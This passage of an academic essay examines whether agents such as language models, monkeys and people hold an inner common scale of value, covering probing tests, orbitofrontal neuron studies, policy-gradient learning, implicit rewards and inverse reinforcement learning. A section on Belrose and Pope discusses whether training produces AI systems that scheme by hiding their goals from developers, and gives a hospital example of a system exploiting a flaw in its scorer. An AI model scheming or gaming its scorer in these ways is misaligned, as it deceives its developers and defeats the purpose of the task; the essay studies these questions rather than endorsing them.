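The separation between prediction and valuation matters for safety. If an agent like PlaNet has a mistaken estimate of reward, improving its predictions could make its behaviour worse, since it would pursue the wrong outcomes more competently. An observer who knew only that the agent was failing could not tell which component to fix. Both accounts concern which outcomes an agent favours, but an agent can have a "favoured set" of outcomes without favouring some more than others, so an internally represented goal in this sense doesn't have to include a preference strength.

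### Three tests of an evaluative representation

Gilg and colleagues propose three tests for whether an internal state of a language model is an evaluative representation:

1. A reading of the state forecasts the model's choices, including choices among new kinds of task and under new prompts.
2. If a new context makes the model favour a task more or less, the state's response to that task shifts too.
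3. Altering the state alters the model's choices.

In the second test, a prompt that tells a model it adores cheese should raise an evaluative representation of a task about cheese but leave a representation of the task's topic much the same. Gilg and colleagues report that one direction in Gemma-3-27B passes all three tests, though this may not rule out every descriptive explanation.

Philosophers have proposed similar standards for representation in general. In "Operationalizing representation in natural language processing" (2023), Jacqueline Harding argues that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Information alone is not enough because, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, even smoke carries information about fire.

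Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for a state to count as a belief, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use. They propose looking for beliefs inside the network because the usual behavioural methods work poorly on language models. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar for a correct forecast, but a model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. However, researchers can read and alter every activation in a model, which nobody can do to a brain. Models that act through software now supply more behavioural evidence than they did in 2024, but complete internal access is still an advantage.

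| Requirement on the internal state | Gilg and colleagues | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It tracks what it is supposed to represent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It does so across different subjects | Yes | No | Yes |
| The system uses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It changes with the agent's evaluation | Yes | No | No |
| Its contents fit together | No | No | Yes |
| It can be wrong | No | Yes | No |

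The three tests do not require coherence, which matters most for preference strength. An internal state could predict most choices, follow changes in evaluation and affect what the model does, even if the preference strengths derived from it did not add up like distances on a single scale. Researchers would have to check separately that equal differences in the state correspond to equally strong preferences, whether the options are similar or unlike.

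Whether a preference must be able to be wrong is less settled. Harding requires that representations can be wrong, because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this requirement on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. On Carruthers's account, a valuation is wrong when it doesn't match adaptive value. A realist without such an independent standard could still count some valuations as wrong, such as when an agent mistakes one option for another and gives it the other's value.

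### Monkeys choosing between juices

The best-developed evidence for a valuation that causes choice comes from monkeys. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys two juices at a time in varying amounts. Each offer appeared on one side of a screen as a set of squares, whose colour indicated the juice and whose number indicated the amount. The monkey chose by looking at one side.

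A monkey usually chose the drink it liked better when the amounts were equal, but switched when offered enough of the other. Suppose it is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of water. If value rises in proportion to amount, the monkey values a drop of grape juice three times as much as a drop of water. We can infer this utility scale from its choices, but those choices don't require a scale in its brain.

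Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also recorded individual neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes. Some neurons' firing rates varied with the value of one of the juices on offer. Others varied with the value of the juice the monkey chose, and the firing of a third group depended only on which juice it chose. The neurons' activity didn't depend on the side of the screen where an offer appeared or the direction in which the monkey moved its eyes.

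In the example above, a neuron that encodes chosen value would fire equally for two drops of grape juice and six drops of water. The two offers differ in taste, colour and amount but have the same value to the monkey. Neuroscientists call a signal like this a common currency, because it measures different goods in the same units. In *The root of all value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies of people and identified an area low in the middle of the frontal cortex whose activity tracks the value of rewards as different as food and money.

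Other experiments bear on whether such neurons follow changes in evaluation. In the 1980s, Edmund Rolls and colleagues fed monkeys glucose until they no longer wanted it. Neurons in part of the orbitofrontal cortex that had responded to the taste of glucose almost stopped responding to the same taste, while their responses to other foods changed much less.

All of these results are correlations. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Sébastien Ballesta, Weikang Shi and colleagues (2020) tested for causation by passing electric current through the area while monkeys considered offers. This was difficult because the neurons that encode the values of the two juices are mixed together, so the current excites both groups. If it raised both values equally, the choice would not change.

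They avoided this problem by using a known property of the neurons. Each group adjusts its sensitivity so that its firing range covers the range of values on offer in that session. Suppose grape juice varies in value from 0 to 10 and apple juice from 0 to 4, and both groups of neurons fire between 0 and 20 times a second. One extra spike per second then stands for 0.5 units of value in the grape neurons but only 0.2 in the apple neurons. If a weak current adds two spikes per second to both groups, grape juice gains 1 unit and apple juice gains 0.4, so the current should shift the monkey's choices toward grape.

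Weak stimulation shifted choices toward the juice with the wider range of values, and the shift was larger when the ranges differed more. This is hard to explain as a general disturbance, since the same kind of current shifted choices toward different juices depending on what else the monkey had been offered. A stronger current disrupted both valuation and comparison and made the monkeys' choices more erratic.

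Gilg and colleagues' steering experiments are better controlled in one respect, because the researchers can raise the activations for one task and lower them for the other. The advantage of the monkey experiments is that the researchers predicted the direction and relative size of the effect from how the neurons encode value. In a comparable experiment on a network, researchers would predict how far a given change in activations should shift its choices. Some neuroscientists dispute that the monkeys' neurons encode value on a common scale. Even if the neurons do, the result shows how monkeys choose between juices. It doesn't show that anything without such a mechanism lacks preferences, which is a philosophical claim.

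### Goals without degrees

A realist also has to allow for goals that an agent doesn't store as amounts of value, and Abel and Ho describe several. A planning program may store a goal as a condition that is either true or false, such as "the parcel is at the depot". A formula in temporal logic can also require that events happen in a certain order or that something never happens. A goal can also be a small program that awards points for a pattern of events, much as the rules of a game do.

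Some of these goals cannot be expressed by attaching a reward to each situation and action. Abel and Ho discuss a theorem about dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In any environment of a standard finite kind, there is at least one division for which no such rewards make every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one.

For example, an agent walks through two rooms and takes the left or right door in each, and its choice in the first room doesn't affect which room comes next. The goal is to take the same side both times. Let the rewards for left and right be *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second. The acceptable policies earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, while the unacceptable ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. The two totals in each pair add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable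 ones. They can if the reward in the second room is allowed to depend on which door the agent took in the first.

An observer can still describe the goal with utilities, assigning 1 to success and 0 to failure. But these numbers don't measure how much the agent wants to succeed or show what it would do if the goal conflicted with another. It might weigh the two goals against each other, or always put one first and use the other only to break ties. In the second case, it has real priorities but no rate at which it would trade one goal for the other.

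A goal that doesn't come in degrees can still produce graded valuations of actions. A program whose only goal is to win at Go has to compare positions by how likely it is to win from them. A position with a 90% chance of winning is better for it than one with a 60% chance, so its internal estimates predict its moves, and altering them would alter its moves. But the two positions differ in the chance of winning, and the program's goal of winning is equally strong in both. Gilg and colleagues' second test could help distinguish an estimate of the chance of winning from a measure of how good a position is for the program. If the program switched to trying to lose, the estimate would stay the same for each position, while the measure would reverse.

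Language agents' goals are often even less numerical. The agent that planned the Valentine's Day party was given its goal as an English sentence in its prompt. Changing that sentence could change what the agent did, even if no activation encoded how much it favoured a party over a quiet evening. If a probe found no value scale in such an agent, that would be evidence against an inner preference strength, but not against an inner goal.

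## The view that there is no common scale

Some psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers think an agent can choose in an orderly way without placing its options on a common value scale. They accept that something inside the agent produces its choices but doubt that it measures how good each option is. An agent might only compare options with each other, repeat whatever was rewarded before, or follow different tendencies in different situations. How strongly it prefers one thing to another would then depend on the situation, and no quantity inside it would correspond to that strength across all its choices.

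### Comparison without a scale

In some theories, people only ever register which of two things is better. *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) compares this to a pan balance, which tips toward the heavier of two objects but doesn't show what either one weighs. One such theory is decision by sampling, which Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006. On this theory, a person judges a sum of money by comparing it with a few others that she remembers or can see. Each comparison shows only which sum is larger, and the proportion of comparisons in which a sum is larger serves as its value for the moment.

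Suppose she has recently seen prizes of £5, £10, £20, £40 and £80. A prize of £50 is larger than four of the five and scores 0.8, while a prize of £100 is larger than all of them and scores 1. If she had instead seen £20, £60, £70, £90 and £150, the £50 would score only 0.2 and the £100 would score 0.8. She prefers £100 in both cases, but the gap is 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second, so her preference is three times as strong in the second case even though she is still comparing £50 with £100.

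The theory can also explain why an extra £100 seems to matter less to people who already have a lot. Most people come across small sums more often than large ones, so going from £100 to £200 moves past more of the amounts they remember than going from £900 to £1,000. Economists usually explain the effect with a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows, whereas decision by sampling explains it by which amounts people have seen.

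Vlaev and colleagues review experiments in which people's valuations shift with the alternatives. In one, people picked the sum they thought a 50% chance of £200 was worth. The most popular answer was £60 when the options ran from £40 to £70, and £100 when they ran from £90 to £120. In another, people could pay to avoid electric shocks. They offered more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks were mild than when they were severe. They also offered about twice as much when the experimenters gave them 80p per trial instead of 40p.

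These results are strong evidence against a fixed scale, but an agent could still compute values and adjust them to the alternatives. Vlaev and colleagues consider pure comparison the simpler explanation, though they leave open what evidence would distinguish the two. They note that someone who always compares against the same background will make stable choices, so stable choices don't count against their view.

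### Options that differ in several ways

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people lack a common scale even when options are good in different ways, which is when one seems most useful. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work) and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, while the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university can tell who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown think there is no further quantity, such as academic quality, that determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. If so, the exact sizes of the differences don't help with the trade-off, and the university might as well record only who ranks first on each measure.

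Choosing by rank can lead to trouble, however. Walasek and Brown give an example with three apartments, A, B and C, which rank as follows:

| Attribute | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | A | B | C |
| Rent | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

Apartment A beats apartment B on location and size, and B beats apartment C on location and rent, but C beats A on rent and size. A tenant who prefers whichever apartment wins on more attributes therefore has circular preferences, which no set of utilities can reproduce. The same problem arises in elections, with voters in place of attributes. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and Walasek and Brown apply his theorem to a single person's choices.

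An agent can avoid circular preferences without a common scale by considering the attributes in a fixed order. If the tenant always picks the best location and uses rent only to break ties, her choices will be consistent, but no saving in rent will make up for a worse location.

The priority heuristic is a looser rule of this kind for gambles. A person first compares the worst outcomes and decides by them if they differ enough. If they don't, she compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and if those are also close, she compares the best outcomes. This rule produces the choices in Allais's example, which no assignment of utilities can. In the first pair, she takes the certain $2,400 because the gamble might pay nothing. In the other pair, both gambles might pay nothing, and the chances of that, 67% and 66%, are too close to matter. She therefore picks the gamble that could pay $2,500 over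 the one that could pay $2,400.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Reinforcement learning does not require an agent to learn a value scale, even though reward is a number. DQN, the Atari-playing network, does learn an estimate of how good each move is. But Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, describe a simpler family of methods, called policy gradients, which adjust the agent's tendencies to act without first estimating the value of each action. They argue that these methods explain some recent findings about people and animals more simply than value learning does.

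The basic policy-gradient update is

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action *a* in situation *s*. R is the total reward that followed the action, and α sets the step size. The last term, ∇ ln π(a | s), is the direction to change θ that makes the action more likely. The update therefore raises the action's probability more when the reward is larger.

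Suppose an agent can press a left lever for 1 drop of juice or a right lever for 2. For each lever, it stores one number, its tendency to press that lever. The log-odds of pressing right are the right tendency minus the left. Both tendencies start at 0, so each lever has a 50% chance of being pressed. If the agent presses right and the learning rate α is 0.1, the update raises the right tendency by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and lowers the left tendency by the same amount. The chance of pressing right rises to 55%. The agent doesn't use that reward again, and nothing in it records that the right lever gives 2 drops.

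The gap between the tendencies is also a poor record of how much better the right lever is. If *p* is the current chance of pressing right, the gap grows on average by

2 × α × p × (1 − p) × (difference in reward)

with each press. Only the difference in reward appears, so levers that give 101 and 102 drops would have the same average effect as levers that give 1 and 2. With small steps, doubling the difference also has the same average effect as doubling the number of presses. A strong tendency could therefore reflect a large advantage or long practice. With enough practice, the agent will press right almost every time even if the advantage is tiny.

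In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) give an example with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops. An agent that learns this way may end up always choosing the third action, or always the fourth. Its final tendencies could be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The third and fourth actions would then have completely different tendencies despite being equally good, while the first and second would have the same tendency even though the second yields more.

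People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one. This makes sense if they had learned to favour one option and avoid the other within each pair, but not if they had learned what each option was worth. However, they could also make this mistake if they had learned each option's value only relative to the other in its pair. There is similar evidence from animals. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) reports that direct policy learning fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched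 model of value learning.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets, covering 594 people, from tasks in which participants learned which response was correct for each of several items. People avoided responses that had already proved wrong when there were few items, but mostly failed to do so when there were six. The best-fitting model combined working memory, which tracks outcomes but holds little, with a habit process that strengthened whatever response the person had just made, right or wrong. The habit process could not learn the task alone, but working memory made correct responses more common, and habit then reinforced them. This shows how behaviour that looks like value learning can arise without it. However, the feedback only marked responses as right or wrong, so the study doesn't show how people weigh different kinds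 of goods against each other.

### What the neurons encode

Hayden and Niv also dispute the evidence from monkeys choosing between juices. They argue that neurons whose firing seems to track value, which they define as worth on a common scale, may be encoding something else. In a 1999 experiment, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A signal like this shows which option the monkey prefers on that occasion, so it may be the result of a comparison rather than an input to one.

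Neurons may also encode which option is present. If an experiment uses only three or four options, some neurons will by chance fire most for the best and least for the worst, and so appear to encode value. Hayden and Niv propose testing whether responses add up, as values on a common scale should. If two offers of 0.05 ml of juice appear together for the first time, neurons that encode value should respond much as they do to a single offer of 0.10 ml. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this by 2021.

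The electrical stimulation experiments of Ballesta, Shi and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because the current shifted monkeys' choices in the direction expected if the stimulated neurons encode value. But that prediction depended on the neurons adjusting their sensitivity to the range of values on offer in each session. The result therefore supports a graded measure of value that causes choice, but does not show that one unit of that measure represents the same amount of value from one session to the next. The role of the wider orbitofrontal cortex is also unsettled, since *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that silencing another part of it left choices unchanged.

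### Tendencies that depend on the situation

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, applies a similar idea to whole agents. On this theory, reinforcement learning builds up many separate tendencies in an agent, called shards, rather than one objective. Each shard once led to reward in certain circumstances and becomes active again in similar ones. Shard theorists later looked for such tendencies in a network trained to find cheese in mazes.

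A hypothetical maze agent can go for a coin or for the exit. Its tendency to go for the coin adds 2 to the log-odds of that choice in mazes with blue walls, where it earned most of its coins, and adds nothing in other mazes. Its tendency to head for the exit subtracts 1 in every maze. The agent therefore goes for the coin 73% of the time in mazes with blue walls and 27% of the time in others, although the coin and the exit are the same in both. An observer could fit utilities to its choices in either kind of maze, but the two sets of utilities would rank the coin and the exit in opposite orders.

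Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use a similar picture to reject what they call goal realism, the view that an AI system has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. They are answering an argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme, or hide their real goals from their developers. The argument is that almost any goal could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas only a few goals would make it behave well without scheming. This would be more plausible if a network had a separate slot for its goal that training could fill with nearly anything. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback, because Belrose and Pope also reject the inference that scheming is more likely because more possible goals lead to it.

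Belrose and Pope instead expect networks to learn many context-dependent rules of thumb, which people may summarise as a goal. One of their reasons is that training favours specialising in the current task. A system that could pursue any goal placed in a goal slot would have to keep information that is useless for that task. Their position is close to interpretationism, and they cite Dennett among its supporters, but they also predict what researchers will find inside a network.

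They argue that even an explicit inner objective may not reveal what a system aims at. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for operations, and a second network picks the plan it scores as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The choice depends on both which plans the language model proposes and how the second network scores them. If the language model proposed an enormous number of plans, the winner might be one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, and probably wouldn't be a cunning scheme to prevent lawsuits.

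The example gives a good reason not to infer a system's overall aim from an objective inside it. It is a weaker argument against inner scales, because this system has one. Its second network scores every plan, and changing those scores would change which plan the hospital follows.

### Replies from defenders of a common scale

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that the R in the policy-gradient update is an estimate of value. R generally has to include later rewards as well as the immediate one, and reinforcement-learning researchers define the value of an action as the expected total of these rewards. Policy-gradient agents therefore need values to learn, even though they can act without stored values. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, makes the same point and adds that this total combines rewards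 as different as food and safety.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that such learning is free of value. But the finished agent need not contain the common scale of value that shaped its tendencies. In Brown and Young's experiments, the trained network could run mazes without the program that had calculated its reward. The reply is stronger for people and animals, because they keep learning throughout their lives and have to evaluate outcomes themselves.

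A defender of a common scale could also say that tendencies are just values. The lever agent's tendencies follow the same equation as Bradley–Terry utilities, and the maze agent's two tendencies combine in a common unit, log-odds. An interpretationist might accept these numbers as preference strengths. However, they cover only comparisons between actions available in one situation, and the lever agent's numbers grow with practice as well as with the difference in reward. They may not show how much of one good the agent would give up for another.

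Sripada argues more broadly that an agent that trades off many goods needs some way to combine them, and that a common scale is by far the most efficient. With 20 goods, an agent without a scale might have to store an exchange rate for each of 190 pairs. If one good lost its appeal, it would have to revise 19 of those rates. An agent with a scale could store 20 values and would have to revise only the value of that good.

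Hayden and Niv would answer that agents rarely need so many rates. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't have to value either precisely. She only needs to know whether she is thirsty or has somewhere to go. They add that people are bad at the comparisons a common scale should make easy. For example, a shopper may spend so long choosing between brands of tuna that the time is worth more to her than any money she saves.

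Sripada accepts that people often use shortcuts such as the priority heuristic, but argues that they use value to decide which shortcut to take. In experiments by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, people's choice of strategy fitted a model in which they learn how well each strategy works, counting both its accuracy and the time it takes, and this model did better than three simpler ones. This is evidence that people place strategies on a scale, but someone could compare strategies this way without having a fixed rate at which she would trade food for safety.

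## Why choices alone do not reveal an inner scale

Several arguments, most of them mathematical, show that observing an agent's choices, however many, is not enough to establish whether it has an inner scale. Without further assumptions, more than one account of the agent's workings will fit the same choices. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others, and some barely affect the measurement of preference strength.

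### Two machines that choose alike

Suppose two machines each choose between two crates of fruit at a time. The calculating machine stores a value for each fruit: 3 for apples, 2 for bananas, 1 for cherries and 0 for dates. It uses the Bradley–Terry equation to turn the gap between two values into a probability, so it picks the higher-valued fruit 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. The table machine stores no values for the fruits, only six probabilities, one for each pair, which its designer copied down after watching the calculating machine for a long time.

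The two machines choose each fruit as often as each other. If an observer fits utilities to the choices from five of the six pairs, those utilities predict the choices from the sixth for either machine, so the table machine passes the usual test of coherence.

Suppose that apples start to arrive rotten. Each machine finds this out after choosing apples over bananas, and corrects the number that led to the choice. The calculating machine lowers the value of apples to 0, which changes its figure for apples and bananas to 12%. The table machine lowers its entry for that pair to 12% too, and leaves its other entries alone. Both machines then sample a new fruit, elderberries. The calculating machine gives it a value of 2.5, but the table machine has no entry for it.

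| Choice | Both machines before | Calculating machine after | Table machine after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apples over bananas | 73% | 12% | 12% |
| Apples over cherries | 88% | 27% | 88% |
| Apples over dates | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Elderberries over cherries | – | 82% | No entry |

Behaviour can separate the two machines only if the experimenter changes something, as with the rats and the sugar pellets. Even then the result isn't conclusive, because the designer could have added a rule that updates every entry mentioning a fruit when that fruit rots. The table machine would then have handled the apples as well as the other machine did.

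### Values that an observer can always write down

A standard formula in reinforcement learning connects choices to values. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward that an agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let T be a temperature that sets how random its choices are. A softmax policy makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / T). This is the formula that MacDermott and colleagues applied to the mouse, with Q in place of expected utility and 1/T in place of β. Taking logarithms gives

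ln π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / T

where V(s) = T × ln Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / T), with the sum taken over all the available actions, measures the value of the situation as a whole. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive this for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied.

An observer can also use the formula in reverse, for any agent that gives every action some chance, by setting V to 0 and calculating Q as T × ln π. When the table machine chooses between apples and bananas, before any apples rot, its probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 1, this gives values of −0.31 for apples and −1.31 for bananas. The gap of 1 is the same as in the calculating machine, but the table machine never computes these values.

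*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to language models. At each step, a language model outputs a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The logits can be treated as Q, so every language model's token choices are optimal for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. This is true even of a network with random weights, so it can't be evidence that a particular model values anything.

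The formula isn't evidence against inner values either. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use it as a reason to look for neurons that track how likely a model is to reach a correct answer. They call it a motivation, not a proof, which seems right. The likelihood they look for is also better defined than the V that an observer can set to 0, because anyone can estimate it by letting the model finish the same problem many times.

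The same step from probabilities to values underlies a common way of training language models. Developers often collect people's judgments about which of two responses is better, train a separate reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to score well without straying too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem and rearrange it to give the reward:

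r(x, y) = β × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × ln Z(x)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison between two responses. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly until the first term, the model's implicit reward, is higher for the responses people preferred.

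The implicit reward compares the outputs of two networks, and it depends on which reference model the observer uses. The paper's subtitle, which calls a language model "secretly a reward model", may therefore mislead readers into thinking that the network contains a scale. Suppose the reference model gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20%, and the trained model gives them 60% and 40%. With β = 1, the implicit reward is ln (0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29 for A and ln (0.4 / 0.2) = 0.69 for B. B's reward is 0.98 higher, although the trained model still gives A more often. If the reference model had given the two responses equally often, A's reward would have been 0.41 higher. An observer also can't use the formula to tell whether the model has a stronger preference for answering one prompt well than for answering another well, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response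 to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

An implicit reward can be a poor guide to what a model does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small language model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where only one route in each pair visited every point once and returned to the start. On new pairs, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route. This is possible because a tiny probability can remain tiny even after training multiplies it many times.

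Razin and colleagues also compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which a reward model computes as a weighted sum of its activations. They used the same initial language models and training data for both. Explicit rewards usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses more accurately, which they attribute to implicit rewards depending more on particular tokens. A valuation of what a response means should hold when the response is paraphrased, so this is some evidence that implicit rewards are a poor measure of that valuation.

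### Strong preferences with a lot of noise

A strong preference with a lot of noise can produce the same choice frequencies as a weaker preference with less noise. If the noise is the same in all of an agent's choices, this affects only the unit in which preference strength is measured, but it matters more if the noise varies.

Suppose a language model picks a poem over an essay 90% of the time, and a history question over a geography question 60% of the time. If both choices are equally noisy, the gaps between the options are 2.20 and 0.41 in log odds, so the preference for the poem is more than five times as strong. But if the choice between questions is six times as noisy, perhaps because the questions are harder to compare, its gap is 2.43 on the same scale, and the preference for history is stronger than the preference for the poem.

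Checking whether the gaps add up does not rule this out. The calculating machine's values are 3, 2, 1 and 0, but values of 100, 2, 1 and 0 would produce the same choices if comparisons with apples were 98 times as noisy for bananas, 49.5 times for cherries and about 33 times for dates. Any values in the same order can fit the frequencies if the noise can vary freely from pair to pair. But constant noise is a much more plausible explanation than such exact adjustments. The problem therefore mainly affects comparisons between very different kinds of choice, where there is independent reason to expect the noise to differ.

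Removing the noise from an agent's choices doesn't reveal how strongly it prefers things. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, an agent that always takes the best action doesn't reveal how much better that action is than the alternatives.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

An agent that plans ahead may do something for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose an agent starts in a hall that contains a coin and a door. The door leads to a room with a treasure, and taking either the coin or the treasure ends the run. The table gives two possible sets of rewards for the agent.

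| Action | Rewards for a treasure lover | Rewards for a door lover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the coin | 6 | 6 |
| Open the door | 0 | 9 |
| Take the treasure | 10 | 0 |
| Wait in the treasure room | 0 | −1 |
| Go back to the hall | 0 | −10 |

With the same discount of 0.9 as in the DQN example, opening the door is worth 9 to the treasure lover, which is more than the coin is worth. It is also worth 9 to the door lover, who gets that reward immediately. Once inside, the treasure lover values taking the treasure at 10, waiting a step at 9 and going back at 8.1. The door lover values the same actions at 0, −1 and −1.9. The gaps between the actions' values are identical, so both agents open the door and take the treasure, and they would also make mistakes equally often if their choices were noisy.

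Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the general rule in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Assign any number Φ, called a potential, to each situation. Then add

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount, here 0.9. The best policy stays the same, because the additions along any route cancel except for one that depends only on where the agent started. In the example, Φ is 10 in the treasure room and 0 everywhere else. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

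Cao and colleagues show that many different sets of rewards can explain the choices of an agent with a softmax policy, even if an observer knows the environment, the temperature and every choice probability. A maze with 100 positions and four moves at each has 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so only three are independent, and the observer has 300 facts. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each position. The observer can choose any value for each position and still find rewards that make the agent's policy optimal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for environments where situations and actions vary continuously.

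This ambiguity is about an agent's goals and does not affect how strongly it prefers one action to another in a given situation. Both agents in the example have a preference of exactly 1 for taking the treasure over waiting. But to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, we need to know its rewards. If the door opened onto an empty cupboard, the treasure lover would take the coin, while the door lover would still open the door.

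That prediction depends on the door lover getting its 9 points for opening the door, wherever it leads. If it got them for arriving in the treasure room, it would take the coin too. Its rewards would then follow Ng, Harada and Russell's rule in any maze, and it would make the same choices as the treasure lover however the rooms were rearranged. An interpretationist can say that these two agents want the same thing, but a realist could still ask which set of rewards an agent computes.

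### Preferences and mistakes

People don't always choose what they prefer. They forget, misjudge and give in to habit, so an observer who wants to infer their preferences also has to work out what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer can't work out both from behaviour alone. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the agent's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

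Suppose a language model always picks mathematics over poetry. At least three accounts fit:

- It favours mathematics and picks what it favours.
- It favours poetry and always picks the option it favours less.
- It favours neither, and its planner picks mathematics whatever the rewards are.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account, as scientists usually do in the face of such ambiguity, doesn't help here. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for a planner that ignores rewards need be little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. The same is true of a program for a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. A believable account of a person is likely to be longer, because it has to describe that person's biases in detail. In one experiment,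 for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange accounts are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture informally that a believable account is more complex. They also prove that simplicity cannot separate any account from its opposite, because reversing the sign of every reward, and replacing the planner with one that reverses it back, adds almost nothing to the program.

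*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through small grids toward a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it closer to the key. The model may value keys slightly, or it may have wrongly treated the key as necessary, and these counts fit both explanations.

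The theorem covers only what follows from behaviour, and evidence from inside an agent could rule out some of the explanations that fit its behaviour. An engineer who opened the table machine would find no stored values for its planner to use. A realist can also reject the reversed account by defining a valuation partly by its effects. If a higher inner number makes the agent less likely to choose an option, it is more natural to say that the number measures dislike than that the agent always picks what it likes least.

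Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that preferences can be inferred. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong. Experiments on preference strength also rely on such an assumption. The Bradley–Terry model treats an agent's less frequent choices as errors, so it rules out an agent that usually picks what it favours less. This assumption is reasonable for most agents, but the data do not establish it.

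### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Some writers have argued that advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility, because otherwise they would lose things they value. For example, an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with its original fruit and less money. These arguments, known as coherence arguments, do not necessarily show that such systems will have goals.

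An agent's choices can maximise a utility function without the agent having an inner scale of preference. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), citing the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, explains that any behaviour maximises some utility function if utilities can apply to whole histories. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect maximiser if the exact sequence of twitches it performs has utility 1 and every other sequence has utility 0.

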